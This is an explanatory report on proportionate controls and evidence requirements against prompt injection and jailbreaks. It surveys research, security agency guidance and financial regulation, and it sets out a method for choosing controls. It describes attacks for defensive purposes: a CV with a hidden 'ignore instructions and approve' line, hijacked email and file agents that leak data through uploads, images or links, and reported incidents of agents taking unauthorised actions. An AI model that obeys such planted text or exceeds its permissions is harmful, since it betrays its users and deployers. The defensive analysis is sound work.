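# Proportionality and evidence requirements for prompt injection and jailbreak controls

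## What prompt injection and jailbreak controls are meant to achieve

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on systems built around a large language model, software that produces text by predicting how a given text will continue. A prompt injection is text that the model processes and wrongly follows as an instruction. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developer or deployer has forbidden. A control is any technical or organisational measure meant to make such an attack less likely or less harmful.

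Organisations that use language models (deployers) and the companies that provide the models (suppliers) have to decide which controls a given system needs and what evidence would show that those controls work. Both decisions depend on proportionality, the fit between the harm a system could do and the strength and cost of its protection. A chatbot that recommends novels needs weaker safeguards, and less proof that they work, than an assistant with access to a company's bank account. In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remain relatively few (*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, Infosecurity Magazine).

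### One stream of text

A deployed model usually receives more than what its user typed. The application's developer writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, and the user adds a request. The application then fetches any material the request calls for, such as a web page, email or document. Software joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. The model then repeatedly computes a likely next token and appends it to the sequence.

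In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), illustrates the danger with a tool for recruiters. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the application inserts each candidate's CV after that instruction. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. A human reader sees nothing unusual, but the model receives the line in the same stream as the developer's instruction and may act on it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system later reads for someone else.

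Suppliers tag each part of the text a model receives as system prompt, user message or tool output. Each tag is supposed to carry a different authority, so that the model can use information from a retrieved web page without following instructions in it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models maintain these distinctions internally. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to recognise which tag enclosed a passage. They used the same training passages under every tag, so the probes could only learn from the effect of the tag. When they ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, the style of the writing had more influence than the tags. The probes classified passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83%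 with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user input.

That was one conversation with one model, though Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in others. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (a model that can take actions, such as opening files) leak data, the success rate also rose with confusion about roles, from 2% where the probes found the least to 70% where they found the most.

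### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, as he explains in a passage reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A careless program builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a web form between fragments of SQL, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname may be able to read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the visitor's text separately as the value. The database fixes the command's structure without using that text, so it never interprets any of it as an instruction.

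David C thinks the analogy with SQL injection has become dangerous, because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. Parameterised queries work, he argues, because a database engine handles commands and data separately, which gives engineers a boundary to enforce. A language model just predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Researchers can train a model to favour real instructions over lookalikes in the data, mark the data as data, or try to detect attacks, but each of these methods tries to add a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks. Engineers may well never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

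David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, an email assistant may be allowed to search its owner's mailbox and send messages. A stranger has neither permission but can email the owner, and if the assistant follows an instruction in that email, the stranger has in effect used the assistant's privileges. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the NCSC repeated the point in September 2026, saying that whoever exploits an agent could gain the data, services and privileges that the agent legitimately held. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it check who authorized each request. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" because it receives the owner's request and the stranger's email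 as one text and so cannot make that check reliably.

On this view some risk remains after every measure, and somebody in the organisation must accept or refuse it. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He worries about a repeat of SQL injection. By the time those attacks peaked, around 2010, many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves, and it took a decade of breaches to change the defaults.

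The argument's premise is hardly disputed. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks on AI systems in use, also finds no equivalent of the parameterised query, and Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, quotes OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, calling the problem "unsolved". David C states the conclusion as likely in some places and as certain in others, but the lack of an enforced boundary in current models does not prove that no future design could have one. The argument also concerns only the model, and the software around it can still guarantee some outcomes. For example, a recruitment tool with no means of sending email will send none, whatever a CV contains. The residual risk therefore depends on which outcome an organisation cares about, and the organisation has to state that outcome before anyone can say how well a control performs.

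### Who attacks whom

People often write "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, a habit Willison (2024) objected to. By his definition, an injection requires untrusted text to be combined with a trusted prompt, while a jailbreak subverts the safety filters built into the model. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, applies this distinction strictly. Coaxing forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt counts as a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no application instructions to override. If a user makes a translation tool write code, that is an injection that breaks only the application's rules. OWASP, however, treats jailbreaks as a type of direct prompt injection aimed at the supplier's safety training. Readers of a test result labelled with either term therefore need to check which attacks the testers counted.

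When choosing controls, who the attacker is matters more than how the attack works. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider turns the system against its user or owner, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and gets around a rule set by the supplier or deployer. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the same contrast, with the jailbreaker typically controlling the model's input directly and an indirect injection attacker planting text in material that an agent will retrieve.

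The victims of an indirect injection are usually easy to name, such as the recruiter who interviews the wrong person or the owner of a mailbox whose contents leak. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper about attacks on users of code-writing models, observes that it is often unclear who the victim of a jailbreak is. OWASP holds that a direct attack normally affects only the user who makes it, but that seems too narrow given its own examples. In two of them, a delivery company's chatbot spoke offensively and a car seller's chatbot was drawn into statements that might bind the seller. Both harm the deployer. Another example, a request for police officers' home addresses, puts people outside the conversation at risk.

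The intended outcomes differ accordingly. The deployer wants indirect injection controls to stop outside content from triggering any action or disclosure that the user did not ask for. The supplier and the deployer want jailbreak controls to keep forbidden content from appearing, however the user phrases the request. Asking the user to approve an action helps when a stranger's email prompted it, but is useless when the user is the attacker. Suspending an account can stop a persistent jailbreaker, but someone who plants an injection in a web page has no account to suspend. Cutting the model off from other systems limits what an injection can do, but hardly affects a jailbreak whose harm lies in the answer itself, so preventing that harm depends on training and output screening. A system may well need both sets of controls because the attacks can compound. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic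 Action* (2026) gives the example of an injection that hijacks an agent and then induces unsafe use of its tools.

### The families of control

Most of the available measures belong to one of five families.

- Model training: the supplier rewards the model for refusing forbidden requests and for ignoring instructions in retrieved material. Training helps but does not protect sufficiently by itself, according to a Center for Internet Security report covered in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*.
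- Input and output screening: filters, or a second model, inspect what enters and leaves the main model and block or flag what looks like an attack or a forbidden answer. Lists of known bad phrases are a weak variant, David C warns, because an attacker can reword without end.
- Permissions and isolation: ordinary software limits which data the system can reach and which actions it can take, or confines it to a sealed environment. OpenAI's Atlas browser, for example, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without the user's credentials. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that the NCSC was urging such sandboxing and tight access controls for agents.
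- Human approval: a person confirms selected actions before the system carries them out. OWASP cautions that approvers tire quickly when most requests are benign.
- Monitoring and response: staff or software watch logs of inputs, outputs and tool use, and can stop a session or revoke its credentials. Since attackers usually have to refine an attack, David C notes, failed tool calls may give early warning.

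A permission check is a deterministic control, a rule that software outside the model enforces the same way every time. Training and screening are probabilistic, which means they work only some of the time. Attackers who adapt to these defences have beaten most of the published ones that researchers tested. Willison regards 99% protection as a failing grade in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the gap. OWASP recommends combining all of these controls, on the assumption that some injections will still get through. Despite this difference, both want limits on what the system can reach or do, to contain the damage when an injection succeeds. David C also puts deterministic safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out.

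### From a vague aim to an intended outcome

An intended outcome is the checkable result that a control exists to produce. "Resist prompt injection" can't be tested because it doesn't define failure. For a recruiter's CV-screening tool, a testable outcome might be that an instruction hidden in a CV never changes whether the tool shortlists the candidate. This identifies an attacker (the candidate), a channel (the CV) and an observable event (the shortlisting). A tester can run the CVs of unqualified candidates with and without a hidden instruction, repeating each run because a model may answer the same input differently, and compare the decisions.

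A CV is meant to influence the decision, so the outcome cannot rule out all influence without preventing the tool from doing its job. The hidden text in the test must therefore contain no information about the candidate's merits. Another outcome, such as no applicant's personal data leaving the system through the tool, needs its own test because the tool could pass one test and fail the other.

Ye and colleagues measured an outcome of this kind in one of their experiments. They gave an agent access to a command line and a file of secrets, asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction, and ran 100 attacks. An attack succeeded if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server, which could be checked without judging whether the model seemed "influenced". Jailbreak outcomes are seldom so easy to check, because a person or another model must judge whether an answer supplies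 the forbidden content. Unless written criteria are agreed before the test, the result will vary with the judge.

### Installed, operating, effective

When a vendor or an engineer reports that a control "works", they can be making three different claims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes these in its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), in which assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

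Suppose the recruiter buys a filter that holds back CVs containing suspicious instructions. An inspection can establish whether the filter is correctly installed, so that every CV passes through it, including those that arrive by email or as scans. A tester can check whether it operates as designed by submitting examples of what it should catch and seeing whether it holds them back. Whether it produces the intended outcome depends on how the whole system performs against an attacker. A filter that is properly installed and operates as designed can still fail if candidates word their instructions in ways its designers did not foresee. Equally, the filter may not be the reason that hidden text has got nobody shortlisted. Perhaps no candidate has tried it, or the model ignores such text anyway. Running the same attacks with the filter on and off shows how much it contributes.

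When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it announced a "watch mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub and an online banking site, and both times the agent continued after he switched to another application. His trial was brief, and OpenAI may not have classed those pages as sensitive. Still, a deployer who relied on the announcement would have known that the feature existed but not when it would activate.

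NIST's glossary defines a *security control assessment* as an evaluation of "the extent to which" controls meet these conditions. For a probabilistic control, that extent is a rate. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. False positive rate is the share of harmless inputs or actions that a control wrongly blocks.

Suppose a tester writes 40 different hidden instructions for the recruiter's tool and submits each five times, making 200 attempts. The tool shortlists the unqualified candidate in 10 of them, so the attack success rate is 5% per attempt. If those 10 successes came from eight different instructions, then 20% of the instructions (8/40) worked at least once. The 20% figure is more informative where a candidate can apply repeatedly. A success rate reported without its unit could be either figure. The tester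 also submits 1,000 honest CVs and the filter holds back 30, a false positive rate of 3%. If 20 of 5,000 real applications contained an attack, the filter would hold back about 149 honest CVs (3% of 4,980) and at most 20 hostile ones.

The two rates need to be read together, because a filter that blocked every CV would have an attack success rate of zero. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks are tested. In Ye and colleagues' file-theft task, a standard injection succeeded in 0 to 2% of runs on every model but one, while a different attack on the same task succeeded in 56 to 70%.

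## What laws, standards and official guidance ask for

Most laws and standards call for "appropriate" or "proportionate" measures without setting a maximum acceptable attack success rate. They differ more in the evidence an organisation must be able to produce and in what makes a control apply, which may be the system's purpose, the secrecy of its data or the harm it could do. The European Union's AI Act is binding, while most official texts about agents are only advice.

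### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its main cybersecurity requirements to "high-risk" systems. These include systems intended for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The recruiter's CV-screening tool would therefore normally count as high-risk, but an assistant that searches its owner's mailbox and sends messages would normally not, even though a successful injection could do more damage through it. The category depends on the intended use, so giving a system more data or more powerful tools does not by itself bring it under these requirements.

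Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The technical measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they should address the attacks listed in the article, including inputs designed to make a model err and tampering with training data. The list does not name prompt injection, but the general wording seems to cover a candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, since the candidate is an outsider trying to change the tool's output. It is less clear whether the wording covers jailbreaks, because the attacker is usually someone whom the deployer allows to use the system and so may not be an "unauthorised third party".

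The provider, the Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, is mainly responsible for producing proof. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it defined beforehand. Under Article 13, the provider must state in the instructions for use what level of cybersecurity it tested for and what level deployers can expect. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, but these articles push the provider to choose one before it sees the results. Suppose the provider of the CV tool decides that hidden text may change at most 1% of shortlisting decisions. A test result of 5% is then a failure, whereas a provider with no prior threshold could call the same result acceptable.

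These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The supporting standard on AI cybersecurity is also late, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting it in late 2025. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. Without that standard, a provider has to defend its own reading of "appropriate".

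The Commission published a voluntary code of practice for suppliers of general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Signatories commit to safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. How much robustness is sufficient depends on the supplier's own criteria for accepting risks such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. A delivery company whose chatbot swears at customers gains little from this commitment, because a supplier can meet it without testing for that kind of failure.

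### Security agencies on agents

EN 304 223, a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), sets baseline security requirements for AI that do not depend on a list of high-risk uses. It is based on a code of practice that the UK government issued in January 2025. The standard requires developers to test their models and systems before release and operators to test again before deployment, but it only recommends using independent testers. The baseline gives every organisation a place to start, but it is less helpful for deciding how much more testing an agent with access to a bank account needs than a chatbot that suggests books.

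*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, ties controls to individual actions. Deployers should classify the actions an agent can take by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-impact actions should require human approval, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need it. Where agents work together, the agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a human also approves high-stakes ones. However, agreement among agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model and read the same planted text.

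As evidence, the agencies recommend red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, and evaluations that vary the agent's autonomy, tools and surroundings. They acknowledge that such evaluations currently provide little evidence, because small changes in wording can alter the results, the tests capture only part of real conditions, and a model may behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies say these gaps make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

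The guidance is less clear about how much agents should be allowed to do. In the introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Later they recommend phased deployment "with progressively increasing access and autonomy" and approval procedures for high-stakes actions. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would hardly need those procedures.

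Part of the conflict disappears because an agent can gain autonomy without its task becoming riskier. An agent that sorts public enquiries might begin by proposing a label for each one and later apply the labels on its own, and the task would remain low-risk. The agencies seem to have something like this distinction in mind when they ask for mechanisms that stop agents approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier activities by themselves. But wider access usually lets an attacker do more with a hijacked agent, so the distinction does not fully resolve the conflict.

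The restriction is better read as temporary. The agencies advise organisations to begin with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and to put containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. Continuous evaluation is supposed to show when an agent is ready for a larger role, but the agencies doubt that anyone can reliably validate an agent's security. Good evaluation results are therefore weak grounds for moving an agent to sensitive work. A limit enforced outside the model gives better grounds. For example, if ordinary software caps an agent's payments at a trivial sum, the task is less risky because a hijacked agent cannot empty the account.

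The UK's NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Mascellino, it wants organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs, and then to threat-model its prompts, tools, networks and accessible services. Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, how, and with what result. The findings determine which additional controls the system needs. For higher-risk activity, the NCSC also expects a named person to be responsible for the agent, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene.

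In its interim advice, the NCSC warns against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. This implies that a deployer needs more evidence than the supplier's test results for the model. The NCSC also tells organisations to check regularly whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate to their risk tolerance. However, an injection may harm job applicants or people whose letters are in the mailbox, and a deployer that considers only its own losses could tolerate more risk than those people would. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

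### Naming a technique or naming a result

Australia's Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalogue of numbered security controls maintained by the Australian Signals Directorate, has a simpler rule for deciding which controls apply. Each control is marked with the system classifications it applies to, from non-classified through OFFICIAL: Sensitive and PROTECTED to SECRET and TOP SECRET. An organisation establishes its system's classification, selects the controls with the matching marking and tailors them to its own risks. An assessor can easily check the first two steps. But a classification reflects the harm a leak of information would cause, and is little guide to what a system can do. An agent that pays invoices could lose a great deal of money even if it handles nothing classified.

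One way to write a control is to name a technique. The manual's ISM-1924, as worded in 2025, called for language-model applications to evaluate the "sentence perplexity" of user prompts to detect adversarial suffixes. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. Some automated jailbreaks add a suffix of near-gibberish to a request, which a filter can detect because the text is so improbable.

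An assessor can confirm that an application has a perplexity filter, but this is weak evidence that the application is secure. An attack written in fluent prose has normal perplexity, so it passes the filter. A filter on user prompts also does not check the emails or CVs that carry indirect injections, so an organisation could comply fully with ISM-1924 and have no protection against instructions hidden in job applications. The directorate did not list ISM-1924 among the controls it changed or withdrew in September 2026.

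The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) records a change to ISM-2113, the control on human approval. The old version recommended that AI applications flag "organisationally defined risky actions" for human approval before execution. The new version recommends that they require human approval before executing sensitive or high-impact actions. It specifies the result, that no such action happens without a person's consent, and lets engineers choose the method. It applies whether the instruction came from an injection, a jailbreak or the model's own mistake, so new attack phrasings do not make it out of date. A tester can try to make the system perform a sensitive action without approval, and even one success, such as an unapproved payment, shows that the control has failed.

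The new wording also has weaknesses. It drops the reference to the organisation defining the risky actions, but somebody still has to decide which actions are "sensitive or high-impact", and a deployer that lists only a few has little to do. Requiring approval also doesn't guarantee that harm is prevented. If a tired employee confirms a fraudulent payment and the money is lost, the application has still complied with ISM-2113.

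The directorate added seven controls for agents in the same revision. ISM-2133 to ISM-2135 call for each agent to have its own identity and an entry in a register that lists its owner, purpose and permissions. The other four concern what an agent can do, and ordinary software can enforce or record most of what they call for. ISM-2156 limits an agent to the tools, functions and permissions its purpose requires, and ISM-2159 calls for central logs of its tool use, external requests and outputs. Under ISM-2157, each tool call must be allowed by both the user's access rights and a separate authorisation for the agent's task. For example, a personnel manager who may read every staff file might ask an agent to summarise one of them. If the authorisation for that task covers only that file, an instruction hidden in the file cannot make the agent open the others.

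ISM-2158 goes further, recommending that organisations treat content an agent retrieves from outside as untrusted even after validating and sanitising it, and prevent it from overriding system instructions, security policies, access controls, tool permissions or approval requirements. Software can protect access controls and permissions because it can apply them without relying on the model. But, as David C argued, engineers have no reliable way to make a model keep system instructions separate from outside content. Taken literally, the control may therefore be impossible to meet fully in any current application whose model reads both together. An assessor would have to accept a low rate of overrides, or look for a design in which an override cannot cause serious harm.

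The manual is more specific than most official texts about when to test. ISM-2118 already recommended vulnerability assessments and penetration tests before a system is deployed and before significant changes. The September revision shortened the interval for repeating them from a year to six months. But the interval is the same however much harm a system could do, and the control does not set a pass mark for prompt injection tests.

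NIST has been developing a comparable tool for the United States since August 2025. Its proposed control overlays adapt an existing catalogue of general security controls to particular uses of AI, including generative AI assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue has baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, and NIST's impact ratings cover damage to a system's integrity and availability as well as its confidentiality. An agent that pays invoices can therefore be rated high-impact even if it holds no secrets, so these ratings are a better starting point for agents than classification alone.

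### Financial supervisors

On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave its examiners a framework for the different ways a bank may use a language model, from tidying up a memo to moving customers' money. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is named after the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. Its main principle is that the intensity of a bank's controls could increase with the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse, more than with the agent's technical sophistication. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

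Examiners may also consider whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is, how broad the system's permissions are and whether its outputs can be traced, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The OCC sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 1 as uses that combine significant autonomy with a possible impact on customers or finances, and Tier 4 as human-controlled uses that expose no customer or financial data. Among the OCC's examples in Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent initiates to customers are in Tier 2.

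The OCC's method gives more weight than the AI Act to what a system can do. Both treat credit decisions as serious, but a payment agent's autonomy and permissions raise its tier under the OCC's method, while classification under the Act depends first on whether the system's use is listed. The OCC does not set fixed controls for each tier, so a bank that places an agent in Tier 1 still has to work out what protection is enough.

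Under the OCC's framework, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of tests may depend on how material the use is, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The tests the OCC mentions include adversarial testing, red teaming and using a language model to judge another system's answers. One round of validation may not be enough when outputs vary from run to run or when a supplier can change the model, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). This matters particularly for prompt injection, because a bank's test results describe the model version it tested, which a supplier may replace without the bank changing anything.

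The most useful idea for a tester is to check an agent's activity against its approved purpose. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank state an agent's boundaries "in terms that can be tested", and adds that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. For example, an agent might answer a customer's question correctly but, following a planted instruction, also look up a second customer's account. If it disclosed nothing from that account, a test of its answers alone would pass it, but a test against its stated boundaries would record a failure.

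The framework is formally optional for banks. The OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, creates no enforceable requirements here, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Examiners may still use it to decide what to ask.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relied on examples instead of tiers. Its *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026, describes good practice and areas for improvement from the FCA's work with firms. It adds no new rules, and firms must apply their existing duties to each use of AI in proportion to its risks and potential impact. The examples of weak practice include firms that deployed AI tools before settling who would govern them, and firms with no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports. At the firms that deployed first, staff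 had no clear way to escalate risks when they emerged.

The FCA also expects firms to stress-test their systems and keep fallback options. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes the assurance the FCA wants for agents as "continuous" and "conditional", which suggests that approval should lapse or be reviewed when circumstances change. These expectations cover AI risk in general, so a firm would have to translate them into specific tests for injection or jailbreaking.

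The FCA took a sterner line in a second publication, on 24 November. It told firms that use agents to "demonstrate that you understand the systems you use", including their autonomy, their risks and the controls they need in real time and under stress. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that firms which fail to meet existing requirements risk financial penalties, bans on individuals and prosecution. Firms keep that responsibility even when they buy the agent from a third party.

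### Is "appropriate" a standard?

The table compares the main texts. The entries for proof cover only what bears on prompt injection and jailbreaks.

| Text | What makes a control apply | What proof it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A listed use, or a safety role in a regulated product | Tests against thresholds set in advance |
| EU code of practice | A model with systemic risk | Evidence that safeguards withstand adversarial pressure |
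| ETSI baseline | Any AI system in scope | Tests before release and before deployment |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on agents | Impact, likelihood and reversibility of each action | Red teaming and continuous evaluation |
| NCSC interim advice | The deployer's threat model | Logs and monitoring of the agent's activity |
| Australian Signals Directorate, security manual | Classification, then the system's own risks | Tests before deployment and every six months |
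| OCC framework | Consequences, autonomy and human oversight | Testing scaled to the importance of the use |
| FCA examples | Existing duties, applied in proportion to risk | A demonstrable grasp of risks and controls |

No entry in the last column gives an acceptable attack success rate. Critics say this kind of regulation leaves firms without a standard. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) made this complaint about joint guidance that US banking regulators issued in April 2026. The new guidance replaced the agencies' earlier guidance on managing model risk, but it excluded generative and agentic AI because these were "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, 2026). Bankers therefore had to work out for themselves how to govern the systems that worried them most.

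The OCC's November framework partly fills that gap, but it is written for examiners and its suggestions are optional. The FCA also leaves firms to judge what is proportionate. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm with limited AI autonomy and close human involvement may reasonably treat parts of the FCA's guidance as less relevant, and predicts that the regulator will ask for more as autonomy grows. A firm cannot tell from this when its present controls will stop being enough. After a successful attack, almost any control can look inadequate in hindsight, and the firm may have nothing to show that its choice was reasonable at the time.

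Regulators reply that the technology changes too quickly for fixed lists. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA describes its examples as illustrative and expects them to evolve. The OCC calls its framework a "living document". ISM-1924, which calls for perplexity filtering, supports the regulators' argument, because a bank that had treated such filtering as the official answer to jailbreaks would have spent money on a defence against only one style of attack.

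But that example is an argument against naming a technique, and a requirement can be specific without naming one. An assessor can check limits on permissions, approval before high-impact actions and central logging, and none of these depends on how the latest attack works. If a list becomes outdated, its owner can revise it, as the Australian Signals Directorate did with ISM-2113. The pace of change therefore doesn't justify vague requirements for deterministic controls.

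Regulators have a stronger case when controls are probabilistic, because no single pass mark would suit every system. If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). That could be tolerable for a chatbot that recommends novels but disastrous for an agent that makes payments. A universal limit would also be easy to meet by testing with weak attacks.

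The AI Act requires thresholds to be set in advance but does not fix one number for everyone. Before testing, a firm can write down the outcome it wants, the failure rate it will accept, the attacks it will test against and its reasons for each. A supervisor can then examine the reasons and later compare the results with the threshold. The written record also gives the firm some defence against being judged in hindsight. A firm can still choose a lax threshold, and the FCA's findings suggest that some firms would not set one at all without pressure. "Appropriate" therefore works as a standard only where someone with the authority to reject the firm's choice actually reviews it, particularly when the harm would fall on people outside the firm.

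## Choosing controls for a particular system

A firm that sets its own threshold must be able to explain how it chose it. Advice from the NCSC, its partner agencies and OpenAI can be combined into one sequence of steps. The deployer first lists what the system reads, what data it can reach and what it can do. It then assumes that an attacker controls all of this, rates the possible harm, and removes any access the task does not need before adding filters. It deploys the system only if someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so.

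### From inventory to decision

For an assistant that manages its owner's email, the untrusted content includes every incoming message, along with attachments, calendar invitations and any stranger's text that a colleague forwards. The data includes the whole mailbox and any password-reset links in it. Some actions are easy to miss because they do not look like actions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that a tool can pass on stolen information by loading an image or offering the user a link to click, because the web address can carry the data.

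The list should name individual actions, because one connection to a product may allow many. OpenAI's guide for companies that deploy agents, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), gives the example of a ticketing service, where searching tickets, changing records and administering the service carry different risks.

The next step is to assume the worst case. David C argues that when a system calls tools, a prompt injection can do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to those tools. The deployer can therefore consider what an attacker could do with the assistant's permissions, without guessing how persuasive a hidden instruction would have to be. This is pessimistic, since a hijacked model may refuse or fail to carry out the attack. But it separates the size of the harm, which a deployer can often estimate, from the chance of a successful attack, which is much harder to estimate.

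The assumption leaves out the harm that people could do by acting on a false answer. Even a model with no tools can output a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user may then send money to the wrong account. The deployer should therefore count this harm too.

The deployer then rates each action by how much harm it could do and whether anyone could undo it. Leaking a price list to a competitor rates as more serious than misfiling an email, because the owner can move the email back but can't undo the leak. OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. In its example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent cannot send one by itself. But it has already read the sensitive records and may be able to disclose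 them by another route, so the deployer needs to limit what it reads as well as what it sends.

The next step is to choose controls, starting with removing access the task doesn't need, because no wording of an attack can make the system use a permission it lacks. Ordinary software can limit the remaining access with spending caps, lists of permitted recipients or read-only connections. OpenAI recommends enforcing such limits as close as possible to the effect, for example by having the payment system itself reject payments above the threshold. A second model can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI warns against relying on it alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically.

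Filters and training are still worth using, because strict limits can make an agent much less useful. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), suggests adding probabilistic controls where deterministic ones alone would not balance security and usefulness.

Someone needs to own the remaining risk. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The NCSC considers an agent not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions. Whoever accepts the risk should be accountable for the loss, such as the finance director for a payment agent. The team that built the agent should not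 be the one to accept the risk, because it has too much interest in launching the agent.

If nobody will accept the risk, the organisation can cut the agent's access further or do without the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping a low-value process.

### Three short rules

Developers who want a quicker check than a full inventory can look for Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out its owner's data, and removing any one of them prevents the theft.

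One of Willison's examples is a connector that gave models access to GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. The connector could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes, so a single tool had all three features. Willison also lists more than a dozen products where researchers had found similar weaknesses. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data could leave. But a vendor cannot do this for a user who combines tools from several sources, because no single vendor controls the combination.

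The trifecta covers only data theft, but an agent can do serious damage without sending anything out, for example by deleting its owner's files on a stranger's instruction. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap and welcomed a rule from Meta that seemed to close it.

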